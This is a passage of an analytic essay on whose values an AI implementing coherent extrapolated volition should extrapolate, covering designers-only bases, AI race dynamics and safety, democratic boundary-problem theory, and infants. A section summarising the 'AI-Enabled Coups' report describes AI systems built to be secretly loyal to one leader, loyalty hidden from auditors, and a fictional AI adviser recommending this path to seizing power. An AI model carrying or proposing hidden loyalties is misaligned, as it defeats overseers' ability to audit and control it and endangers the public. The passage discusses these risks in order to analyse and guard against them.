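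They would tell him, Yudkowsky thinks, not to trust his present self but to extrapolate a version that knew more and had thought longer. They would still fear that his errors were too deep for this to correct, so they would want other people extrapolated too. They cannot get him to include only Muslims, so they would ask for the whole world. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they might also ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam. They then follow the same advice themselves, because their own mistakes may be just as deep. Yudkowsky says he does the same, by asking what he would tell them.

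Removing names is not enough to exclude a designers-only base, because "Extrapolate whoever builds the machine" contains no name. That rule fails the test only when the adviser has to imagine an enemy following it. Imagining a hostile team also excludes several other tempting rules. For example, an adviser who would let a friendly team consult the wisest people it could find would hesitate to let al-Qaeda choose its own wise men.

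Other rules pass the test without including everyone. The AI could extrapolate ten thousand people drawn by lot from the world's population. That rule favors neither team, and the sample would probably resemble humanity fairly closely, but it would leave almost everybody out. A rule that included every living adult but nobody else would also pass, if all the advisers were adults. The test also allows very different weights. The commenter on the Arbital article who invented Carol, the rich woman, asks what someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow should do if they didn't want to be a jerk about it. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living humans or leave everything as it was. People would justifiably object to either policy, but both can be described without naming anyone.

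The test firmly supports "not just you". It also favors a base wide enough to contain both the adviser and the adviser's enemies, and if the adviser might be any living human, that base comes close to including every living human. But the advisers in the story are all living humans, and an adviser who might turn out to be a cow, or a person born in 2150, would want a wider base. The test can't produce a complete list until someone decides whose advice counts, which is close to the question it was meant to answer.

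A supporter of the deferral argument might accept all this and reply that kind designers could apply the test better after extrapolation. But the supporter would hardly accept that reply from the hostile team. If al-Qaeda announced that it would extrapolate only its own members, and that their better selves would surely include the rest of humanity, few outsiders would be reassured. Designers can still refuse to take the test, though. Yudkowsky assumes that the builders already fear they might be wrong, and Dennis has no such fear.

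### Engineers, funders, executives and states

It isn't obvious who would belong to a base limited to "the designers", since an advanced AI project involves many people besides those who write the code. In one of Arbital's examples, Fred funds the project, Grace builds the AI, and Evelyn decides not to oppose it, and the article counts all three as having a hand in the result. It also considers giving contributors a say of their own, weighted by how much they did, how much they could reasonably have expected to accomplish, or how much they did relative to what they could have done. If Fred is a billionaire who gave a hundredth of his fortune and Grace gave ten years of her life, he might get more weight for how much he did, but she would get more for how much she did relative to what she could have done. Evelyn is harder still to place, because counting her restraint as a contribution would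 make nearly everyone on Earth a contributor, while not counting it would exclude people whose restraint the project depended on.

The head of the company may have the best chance of controlling what the AI is told to do, since engineers take instructions and funders are usually further from the work. State officials have a different kind of claim because they can argue that they act for millions of citizens, but that would justify extrapolating the citizens. If only the officials were extrapolated, the citizens would have to rely on the officials' goodwill. Either way, the base would exclude the people of every other country.

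In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that outperforms top human experts to take over a country, including an established democracy. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt this, which is a reason to watch executives and officials more closely than engineers.

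Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI could replace them all. The report cites an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million (10²³ divided by 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ divided by 10¹³) AI workers around the clock. A leader might openly make this workforce loyal to himself. He could also make the loyalty secret and have each generation of AI systems build it into the next, until the military was using them. Or he could keep the most powerful systems for himself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

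The report illustrates this with the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralized US government AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the systems approach superintelligence, he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House, declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure".

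Reeves appears to believe that he is preventing something terrible. Davidson and colleagues list that belief, ideology and personal ambition as possible motives for seizing power, and they think the most plausible plotters start out wanting much less power than they end up with. They don't say how common such people are. The story also shows how a group of designers can shrink before anyone chooses a base. By the time Reeves's AI is powerful enough to matter, his human colleagues are gone, so a base of "the people who built it" might contain only him.

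The report is about AI systems that follow a leader's instructions, not ones that serve what he would want on reflection. An AI that served Reeves's extrapolated volition might well create a better future than one that followed his orders, and it might even persuade him to give the power back. But people watching robots surround the White House could not tell which kind of AI they were facing, and auditors might not know either. Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to become much harder to detect if a developer's own AI is far more capable than its auditors' tools, although they note that detection methods will improve too.

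A mistake could also last, because if one country gained overwhelming military and economic dominance through AI, whoever seized power there might control the rest of the world and could use AI systems to keep pursuing the same goals indefinitely. The report recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and adopt security measures that bind even senior executives. It also recommends that several independent parties have access to the most capable systems and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. It argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support such rules "from behind the veil of ignorance", meaning before they know who will come out on top. Yudkowsky's advice to a hostile team relies on the same idea, that people judge a rule best when they don't know whether they or their rivals will hold power.

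These measures would also keep people outside a project able to resist it. That ability is much of what separates them from other mammals in the Arbital article. If a leader had an AI workforce that made other people's help unnecessary and their anger harmless, the leader would no longer have that reason to include them.

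## Does including everyone remove the reason to race?

Developers racing to build a very powerful AI can save time by doing less safety work. They may race partly because they fear the future a rival's AI would create. If every team planned to extrapolate the values of the same people in the same way, all their AIs would aim at the same future, and that fear would have no basis. A team that cared only about the long-run future would then gain nothing by finishing first, and would have no reason to neglect safety. This argument for including everyone appeals to the developers' own interests, whereas the case against including only the designers rests largely on fairness.

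### Nothing worth fighting over

Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. Those instructions would not mention political parties or disputed provinces, so nobody could tell from them who would benefit. He jokes that one of the random numbers used to start the program might make a reader the ruler of Australia, but the reader can't know which number it is.

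His claim is modest. He sets aside teams whose leaders just want to take over the world and teams that never suspect they might be mistaken. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining teams would have anything to fight over. He thinks two such teams would probably admit to each other that they didn't know either, and could agree not to care in the meantime. He was writing about teams that fight over an AI, not about teams that cut safety to finish first, so the claim about safety needs separate support.

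The Arbital article explains why people with opposed views might accept a common procedure, using the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his own figure into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, especially if it hasn't produced an answer yet.

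Rival developers could be in a similar position. A devout team and a secular team might both agree to extrapolate the values of all humanity, each expecting reflection to bring most people around to its view. At least one team is wrong, so the agreement depends partly on neither knowing how the extrapolation will turn out.

### Everyone alive as an agreement point

Teams that accept the general idea still have to choose the same base. The Arbital article proposes "everyone alive" as the Schelling point. Equal weight for every living person stands out because it requires no list of names and leaves no numbers to haggle over. If one team asked for an extra 2% for its own country, the others could ask why it shouldn't be 1%, or why their countries shouldn't get 3%.

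The commenter who invented Carol disputes this. Another of the imaginary claimants, Evelyn, has many children and wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Governments could also draw on other conventions. The United Nations General Assembly gives each member state one vote whatever its population, and the Security Council gives five states a veto. If states were bargaining over the AI, equal weight for each state might seem as natural as equal weight for each person.

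A supporter of including everyone can reply that the rule the teams agree on doesn't have to be the best or the only reasonable one. A team that dreads a race should back whichever simple rule the others are most likely to accept, because a long argument over a better one gives somebody time to start racing. This reply works only if the teams consider a race much worse than an imperfect choice of whose values count.

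### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how competition affects safety, using a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

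A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out cases where a team considers a rival's success worse than a disaster.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of precaution, s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

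If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

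When μ = 1, a team with no capability that skips every precaution ties with the most capable team possible taking full precautions. Two teams with enmity e = 1 each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because capability matters more and skipping precautions helps a team less.

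The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to compensate. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on its advantage Δ over the second team. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. The table applies the formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

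| Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 33% | Close to 0% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. The model uses no data about real developers, so it is more useful for judging which changes help than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

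### What a shared base does to enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or "agreeing to common aims". A shared extrapolation base would be one such aim. Suppose a team's enmity toward its rival is 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from disliking what the rival's AI would do with the future and 0.1 from the money and prestige it would lose by coming second. If both teams adopt the same base, the 0.4 could disappear, leaving an enmity of 0.1. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster in the model would fall from 42% to 10%. A leader with a capability advantage of 0.2 would raise its safety level from 0.4 to 1, which means full precautions.

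Including everyone would leave the incentives of money and prestige in place. Companies would still want customers, and scientists would still want credit for the discovery. Governments would also worry that a rival state might use its AI to defeat their armies before the AI had extrapolated anyone's values. For some teams, these motives may matter more than any disagreement about the distant future, in which case including everyone would make little difference to how they behaved.

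Sharing a base also doesn't guarantee that two AIs will do the same thing. Yudkowsky points out that even well-meaning programmers who base the AI on all of humanity have to choose how to do it, and that their choice matters. Two teams could extrapolate the same eight billion people but combine their volitions by different rules. They would need to agree on the whole procedure, which is far more complicated than "everyone alive" and much less likely to be an obvious point of agreement.

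The table's bottom row shows that if each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster stays near one in three even as enmity approaches zero. The teams want almost the same thing, but a team that takes extra precautions alone may just lose to a less careful one. If they all agreed to take full precautions, they would have almost nothing to gain by breaking the agreement. A shared base could therefore make a safety agreement much easier to keep, but the teams might still need to make one.

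### How much a shared future must be worth

In the model, every team tries to win. A real developer might also be able to join an agreement to build an AI that serves everyone, and a hypothetical example shows when joining would be in its interest. The developer values sole control of the future at 1 and a disaster at 0. If it races, the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 25%, and the developer has a 40% chance of winning if there is no disaster.

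Suppose first that a rival's victory is worth nothing to the developer. Racing is then worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Joining the agreement is worth 0.95 × S, where S is how much the developer values a future that everyone shares. Joining is better if S is more than 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

If a rival's victory were instead worth 0.5, racing would be worth 0.75 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.525, and S would have to be more than about 0.55. The developer would be harder to win over because losing the race would be less bad for it. If the rival had promised to include everyone no matter what the developer did, losing would be worth S as well, and the threshold would rise to 0.60. A team that wants its rivals to join might therefore do better to promise to include everyone only if its rivals promise the same. But if they refused, carrying out the threat would exclude billions of people who had no part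 in the dispute.

S depends on what the developer wants. Someone who mainly hopes for a long, comfortable life among friends might put it at 0.9 and would join in all three cases. Someone who wants every galaxy arranged in a particular way would get very little from one vote in eight billion. If few other people shared that wish, S could be close to zero, and the developer would race.

### People who would lose influence

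Equal weights take the most influence from people who already have a lot, many of whom could start or fund a race. The commenter on the Arbital article argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would instead massively reduce the influence of "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator". Economic growth would only partly make up for this loss, since abundance does not settle disagreements about the world as a whole.

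Developers could respond by setting weights according to bargaining power. Suppose, in the same example, that every racer is of the most demanding kind, which values a shared future only by its own share of the influence and places no value on a rival's victory. A racer with probability p of finishing first gets 0.75p by racing and 0.95w by joining with a weight of w, so it will join if w is at least 0.79p. The racers' chances of finishing first add up to 1, so together they need 79% of the influence, which leaves 21% for everyone else on Earth.

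Even that 21% is available only because racing is so dangerous. If racing raised the risk of disaster to just 10%, the racers would demand about 95%.

Giving extra weight to those with AI projects would be very unfair to people without one, and it could also encourage more racing. A government that saw its rivals rewarded for their projects would have a reason to start one. Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving extra weight to wise and kind people, because it seemed to him like disenfranchisement. Weighting by power would also disenfranchise people, and it would lack the justification that those who gained influence were better judges.

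Real developers might settle for less weight, because anyone who cares even slightly about strangers also gets something from the strangers' share. Negotiators could also keep the weights equal and offer money, public credit or security guarantees instead. This would suit developers who are racing for those things, but not those who want to decide what happens to the galaxies.

The Arbital article's proposal to give contributors an up-or-down vote is another compromise. Their extrapolated volitions could reject the result for all of humanity but not amend it, so they could block something horrifying without getting a larger share of an acceptable future. But if each team gave this veto only to its own contributors, winning the race would again bring a privilege. To avoid this, the teams would have to give the veto to all of their contributors, whichever team built the AI first.

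### Gaining by leaving others out

A coalition strong enough to build the AI without everyone's help can increase its members' shares by excluding people from the base. Suppose ten blocs each contain a tenth of the world's population, and a majority of the blocs in any agreement can rewrite it. Six blocs can drop the other four, raising their shares from 10% to about 17% each. Four of those six can then drop two and get 25% each. Three of the four can drop one more and get 33% each, and two of the three can drop the last and get half each. A bloc might also try to enlarge its own population before the list of people who count is final.

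A bloc that helps exclude four others has to worry about being excluded next, which is a reason to keep all ten. The four excluded blocs would also have a strong motive to start their own project, because they would have no votes under the smaller agreement and might consider the coalition's victory nearly worthless. Their project would restart the race that the coalition was supposed to prevent.

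These deterrents are weaker against a coalition that already has a clear boundary, such as a military alliance whose members trust one another. They also don't protect people too weak to build an AI or interfere with one. A coalition that wanted only to prevent a race could safely leave those people out.

### Promises that rivals cannot check

A developer that joins an agreement also has to trust the other members. Suppose in the example that S is 0.5, racing is still worth 0.30, and a developer that joins gets nothing if its rival secretly races. If the rival is honest, joining is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The developer should join only if it is at least about 63% sure (0.30/0.475) that the rival is honest.

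That much confidence may be hard to get. Inspectors can count missiles, but an extrapolation base is part of a computer program, and its makers could change it the night before launch. Inspectors would need to check who is in the base, how much each member counts and how the AI idealizes them. They would also have to rule out secret loyalties of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe. Equal weights have an advantage because favoritism toward one group is easier to spot in a rule with no exceptions than in a long table of negotiated weights.

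Inspections would probably reveal how capable each team was, which can be dangerous in the model. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Whether openness helps depends on how much it reduces enmity. Two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 56% risk at an enmity of 0.5. If inspections made all capabilities public but left enmity unchanged, the risk would be 42%, and if they also reduced enmity to 0.1, it would be 10%. But two teams that didn't even know their own capabilities would be safest if no capabilities were revealed.

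A team might also make its promise sincerely and break it after seeing the result. In the Arbital article's example, ancient Greeks build an AI to carry out CEV, look at the future it proposes, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look, they won't be tempted to override the result, but they could miss an error that would turn their world into paperclips. One possible compromise is to let one person see the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. Rival teams would presumably want to choose that person together.

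The promise is even harder to rely on because of the order in which a project would build its AIs. The Arbital article reserves CEV for a project's second advanced AI, so the race would probably be for the first. The winner would have a powerful AI that followed its instructions, and everyone else would be waiting for the winner to build another that served them too. The article suggests setting up commitment mechanisms or checks and balances early, so that whoever is in charge later keeps working on CEV, but it doesn't specify any. One candidate is the recommendation by Davidson and colleagues that several independent parties have access to the most capable systems, so that others could still resist the winner if it tried to break its promise.

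## Can democratic theory say who belongs?

Bargaining between rival developers would do little for people who cannot start or stop an AI project. Democratic theorists have looked for principles that would include people whether or not they have bargaining power. Their answers to the boundary problem (who should belong to the group that decides) were meant for elections but may also help in choosing an extrapolation base.

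### A vote on who may vote

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of a treaty on the future of Northern Ireland. The citizens of Northern Ireland could vote on it alone, or the rest of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic could vote too. A Unionist would regard the United Kingdom as the proper electorate, while an Irish nationalist would call its borders a kind of gerrymandering, and both could be dedicated democrats. Before they could vote on which electorate to use, they would have to decide who could take part in that vote.

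Frederick Whelan named the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it. Robert Dahl had already complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected it. Joseph Schumpeter had earlier proposed letting every people define itself. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, recounts Dahl's reply that this leads to absurdities, since Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Designers who defined the base however they liked could call it democratic in the same empty sense.

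Song and Arrhenius both think Whelan gave up too soon. Song would first ask why democracy is worth having, then use the answer to decide who should take part. Arrhenius distinguishes the ideal of democracy from the procedures people use to approach it. If the ideal is that people should have influence over decisions that affect them, then who is affected is a question about evidence and people's interests, and nobody has to vote on it. Similarly, utilitarians don't define well-being by asking which definition would produce the most of it. Arrhenius adds that Whelan's regress ends anyway once a vote includes everybody.

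Designers could therefore avoid the circularity by arguing for a base instead of voting on one. They would still have to say which beings "everybody" covers. Arrhenius leaves aside those who cannot take part in a vote themselves, such as future generations, though he thinks his solution has implications for them too.

### Everyone the decision might affect

Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray contrast this with theories that start from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Arrhenius shows the principle's appeal with an imaginary nuclear test. The US government can explode a bomb over Nevada, where the fallout will harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. The government holds a referendum, and Americans choose the border. If only citizens should count, nothing is wrong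 with the vote, whereas the all-affected principle explains why Mexicans should have had a say.

*The Right to AI* (2025) uses the principle to argue for public participation in AI, since AI systems influence who gets loans and university places. But the argument starts with the people a decision affects and concludes that citizens have a right to deliberate. These two groups differ whenever a company uses its system abroad.

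As Song explains, Robert Goodin found in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle becomes circular if it covers only people whom a decision actually affects. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group.

In an invented case, an AI can control the weather. If its base were Europeans, it would warm Europe's winters and change nothing elsewhere, so it would affect only Europeans. If its base were all humans, it would adjust rainfall everywhere and affect everyone. The principle requires the base to contain exactly the beings the AI affects, or B = A(B), where A(B) is the set of beings the AI affects when it serves base B. Both bases meet this requirement, so the principle does not determine which one to use.

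In other cases, neither base would have the right members. Suppose the AI would divert the Indian monsoon if its base were only Europeans, but would leave it alone if the base also included Indians. Indians should then be included because the diversion would affect them, but once included they would no longer be affected and so should be left out.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, so membership no longer depends on which option wins. He accepts that this would entitle virtually everyone in the world to vote on every decision. He was writing about human voters, but a powerful AI could also decide what happens to every cow, every later generation and the inhabitants of any planet within its reach. The same reasoning includes all of them if they have interests.

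Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that the principle often confuses having a say with having one's interests considered. In an example she borrows from Robert Nozick, a rejected suitor may be deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but should have no vote on it. The person choosing should still be sensitive to the suitor's feelings. Her distinction resembles the one between direct inclusion and indirect protection, but a law can require officials to consider outsiders' interests, while designers would have to give the AI a separate goal to achieve the same.

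Supporters of the principle reply that it applies only within limits set by individual rights. Goodin (2011) similarly holds in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy could have no limit on who votes but would still need limits on what they vote about. CEV's requirement of broad agreement is a limit of this kind. A very wide base would be less alarming if the AI could not use it to decide whom people marry.

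### When the decision determines who will exist

Even Goodin's version of the principle becomes unstable when a decision determines who will be born. Suppose the AI can either settle Mars or build cities in the oceans. Different couples would meet under each plan, so after a few centuries the two populations would have no one in common. One possible person, Mara, would be born only if the AI settles Mars, and another, Otto, only if it builds in the oceans.

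It is unclear whether the ocean plan affects Mara. If she never exists, there is nobody for it to harm. If preventing her existence counts as affecting her, the base must include everyone who might ever live, though almost none of them will. Including only people who will actually live brings back the circularity. A base containing Mara's generation might choose Mars, and one containing Otto's might choose the oceans, so each choice would produce the generation whose inclusion had justified it.

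An AI that extrapolated the values of both generations would be consulting people about whether they should exist. It would also need a way to count merely possible people, whose number has no obvious limit, and that count could determine the result.

### Everyone under the AI's power

The all-subjected principle, which is meant to be narrower, gives a say to those whom a decision binds. In the version Song discusses, people get a say if they are coerced, because someone who coerces a person makes her an instrument of his will and so owes her a justification. In 2008 Arash Abizadeh argued on these grounds that a state owes foreigners a say in its border controls, because it threatens them with force. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), he argued that the group entitled to decide is in principle unbounded.

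In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) ask when choosing an AI's values coerces its users. They imagine an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. A customer who can easily use another assistant, or go to the shop herself, is no more coerced than someone in a vegan supermarket. If the assistant has become the only practical way to shop, the people who chose its values may be coercing her. Steingrüber and Baum suggest preventing this by keeping several AIs with different values available. That safeguard would fail if one AI controlled the future, because nobody could switch to another.

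They do not conclude that a democratic procedure would make the coercion legitimate, because any such procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some people may reasonably reject. They call this the bootstrapping problem. People who disagree deeply might also agree on too little to regulate an AI, and if designers filled the gaps, they would again be imposing their own values. The same could happen if an extrapolated humanity agreed on very little.

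Valentini objects that coercion doesn't always entitle its target to a say. A woman may have the police keep an intruder out of her apartment without giving him a vote on it. Valentini also asks why coercion should matter more than other ways of reducing a person's options. This question is especially important for an AI that could dam a river or redesign an economy without commanding or threatening anyone. The people it ruined might have no claim to a say under a strict reading of the principle.

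A strict reading also excludes animals, since the AI could fence them in but could not threaten them with punishment. If physical control is enough, the principle covers animals as much as it covers prisoners. The principle also covers people not yet born, if they will live under the AI, but it does not obviously apply to the dead.

### An existing political community

Song would keep the electorate within the territorial state. A state can enforce the equal rights that democracy requires, and its citizens may trust one another enough to compromise and share wealth. Their representatives also know whom they answer to. If each decision had its own electorate, people would spend much of their time arguing about who could vote. A global electorate would be stable, but each person would have very little influence. Voter turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, perhaps because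 people there think their votes might matter.

Most of these advantages would not carry over to an extrapolation base. The AI needs only one list, so it would not have to form a new electorate for each question or depend on turnout. It could combine the volitions of people who would never have trusted each other. But Arrhenius's nuclear test objection becomes much more serious. An AI serving one country's citizens could decide what happened to everyone else for as long as the AI lasted, and national borders would not justify choosing that country over another.

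Song also opposes a world state. She cites Kant's warning that it would become a "soulless despotism", and worries that it would impose one culture and leave each voter with almost no influence. The first two dangers come from a single power ruling everyone, so an AI with that power would pose them no matter whose values it served. Serving only one nation's values would give that nation's members more influence, but it would not protect the rest of the world from tyranny. Limiting what the AI could do would address that danger more directly.

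David Miller proposed as a compromise in 2009 that people whom a foreign government might coerce could send representatives to address its legislature but would have no vote. An AI could do something similar by extrapolating outsiders' objections and presenting them to members of the base. Song does not think Miller's proposal satisfies the coercion principle, because outsiders should have an equal say in how they participate.

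### Power in proportion to stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This would set weights as well as membership, since a being with nothing at stake would have a weight of zero. It can also give non-citizens more say than citizens. Song gives the example of a US trade policy that affects the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many US citizens.

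In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare proportional weighting with a rule proposed by Goodin and Tanasoca, which gives everyone an equal amount of voting power to distribute across decisions. Suppose Ana has three times as much at stake as Ben on each of two questions. Proportional weighting gives her 75% of the power on both. Under the equal-amount rule, Ana and Ben might each have ten points, and if they both split their points evenly between the questions, Ana would have 50% of the power on each. As in the parliamentary model, people cannot gain extra power by having more at stake overall.

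Weighting people in proportion to their stakes could leave those now alive with almost no influence over an indefinite future. If eight billion living people and eight trillion later people had equal stakes, the living would have about 0.1% of the weight. Among the living, someone who expected the AI to keep her alive for a thousand years might count for more than someone who would die next year.

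Thomas Christiano gives a reason to keep weights equal within a state. He claims that citizens have roughly equal stakes because nearly all their fundamental interests are intertwined. Song doubts this, since people's interests are also increasingly intertwined across borders. Christiano's claim may be more plausible for all living humans under one powerful AI, because each of them could lose everything.

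The main difficulty is measuring the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a theory of justice to say what counts as an interest. Designers who did this would have to write a contested moral theory into the AI before it extrapolated anyone's values. They could ask idealized people to judge the stakes instead, but they would first have to choose which people to idealize.

The table applies the four principles to an AI that could affect everyone indefinitely, on the assumption that a being needs interests or a will of its own to qualify.

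| Principle | Living humans | Future people | Animals | The dead | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possibly affected | All | All, and perhaps everyone who might exist | All with interests | Only if events after death can affect their interests | All with interests |
| All subjected | All whom the AI governs, though infants are a hard case | Those who will live under it | Only if physical control is enough | No | Those it governs |
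| Existing community | Members of the chosen community | Only if members admit them | Only if members admit them | Only if members admit them | Only if members admit them |
| Proportional to stakes | All, with unequal weights | Possibly most of the total weight | Weight depends on their interests | As for all possibly affected | Weight depends on their interests |

None of the four principles on its own supports including all living humans and nobody else. The community principle comes closest if humanity counts as one community, but Song thinks solidarity on that scale would be weak or nonexistent.

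### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Elections require voters who can understand the choice and express a view, so in 1989 Dahl proposed including all adult members of an association except transients and people "proved to be mentally defective". An AI that extrapolates volitions doesn't need anyone to vote, so inability to vote is not a reason to leave a being out, though the AI might still find no definite volition to extrapolate. Extrapolation could also remove some inequalities among people who can vote. Song lists money, knowledge and motivation as sources of unequal political influence. With extrapolation, a nurse with no time for politics could contribute as much to the result as a professional lobbyist.

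Competence might still matter if the purpose of including people is to find the right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes the majority more reliable if they judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% with 101. Arrhenius notes that adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong than right.

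Extrapolation should make people better informed, but Condorcet's jury theorem is still a poor argument for including everyone. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of a thousand independent judges would almost never be wrong, so adding billions more would make practically no difference. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the same theorem could support a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that the moral question has a right answer and that the voters' errors are independent. If one AI idealized everyone by the same faulty method, they might all make the same mistake, however many people were included.

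Some exclusions that are excusable in elections would be harder to excuse for an AI. Valentini, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, yet she felt more aggrieved about Brexit. Part of her explanation is that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas giving the whole world a vote for the US president would be completely impractical. An AI that could already extrapolate the values of billions of people would not have that excuse for leaving out one more country.

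Her other explanation is that Britain had changed the terms on which she had moved there, and had not consulted her. A transformative AI would change the terms of life for everyone now alive, which gives them a complaint that people born afterwards would not share. But this would be a reason to include the living, not to exclude later generations.

Electorates can also correct their mistakes. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that broad voting rights came late in the history of democracy, after steps that limited rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable. One widely used index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. In the meantime, people without votes could campaign, strike or leave. But an AI might never revisit its first base, and might be too powerful for excluded people to pressure. Designers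 who followed the historical order would limit the AI's power and make it answerable to people before letting any base determine the long-term future.

Voting also expresses people's equal status in a way that extrapolation may not. Valentini doubts that a coerced minority keeps its autonomy merely because it took part in a vote it lost, but she thinks taking part can show people that they count equally and give them a sense that the decision is theirs. A woman whose volition an AI extrapolates without asking her takes no part and may never learn that it happened. Publicly giving everyone equal weight might still convey some respect, much as equal constitutional rights do for people who never use them, though leaving out her nation would convey contempt far more clearly.

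Song describes a related disagreement over what justifying coercion requires. Liberal theorists tend to ask whether people could reasonably reject an institution, so a hypothetical justification may be enough. Democratic theorists want people to have a real opportunity to take part. Extrapolation starts from actual people, but the agreement it produces is hypothetical because only their idealized versions have agreed. Designers could hold a referendum on the plan before starting the AI. That would give living adults a real say, but the designers would have to choose the electorate, and infants, animals and people not yet born could not vote.

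## How should infants and people with severe cognitive impairment or dementia be counted?

A base of all living humans includes many people with few settled wishes to extrapolate. Babies have no opinions about the long-term future. Some adults have never learned to speak, and many people with advanced dementia have lost the convictions they once had. Principles from democratic theory can justify including them all, but the AI would still need some way to work out what they want.

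### A six-month-old's volition

Yudkowsky raises this problem when he asks why an AI shouldn't grant each individual's extrapolated wish instead of combining everyone's. He answers that the AI might find that infants, people with brain damage or Alzheimer's patients lacked the moral and social complexity to want rescuing in the sense that most people mean by the word. The idea of becoming an adult human is in a six-month-old's genes and her parents, but not in her own mind. An AI that consulted only a smarter, better-informed version of her mind might turn her into a kind of super-infant instead of letting her grow up.

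Yudkowsky would therefore let humanity's combined volition decide what should happen to such minds. If the extrapolated majority thought each person's own volition should govern their life, it could switch to that system. An AI that began with separate individual volitions could never switch to a collective one, because it would have no procedure for changing the rules they all lived under. He doesn't claim to know what the majority would choose. It might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. A later civilization, used to much stranger minds, might let super-infants go their own way.

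This answer leaves open how babies should be counted. The first round already includes them, so the AI has to extrapolate them before any majority can decide how it should do so. Babies under one make up less than 2% of humanity, but a mistake here could still matter because they differ from one another much less than adults do. If the AI extrapolated their minds as they are now, more than 100 million nearly identical volitions might agree with one another more strongly than any group of adults of the same size.

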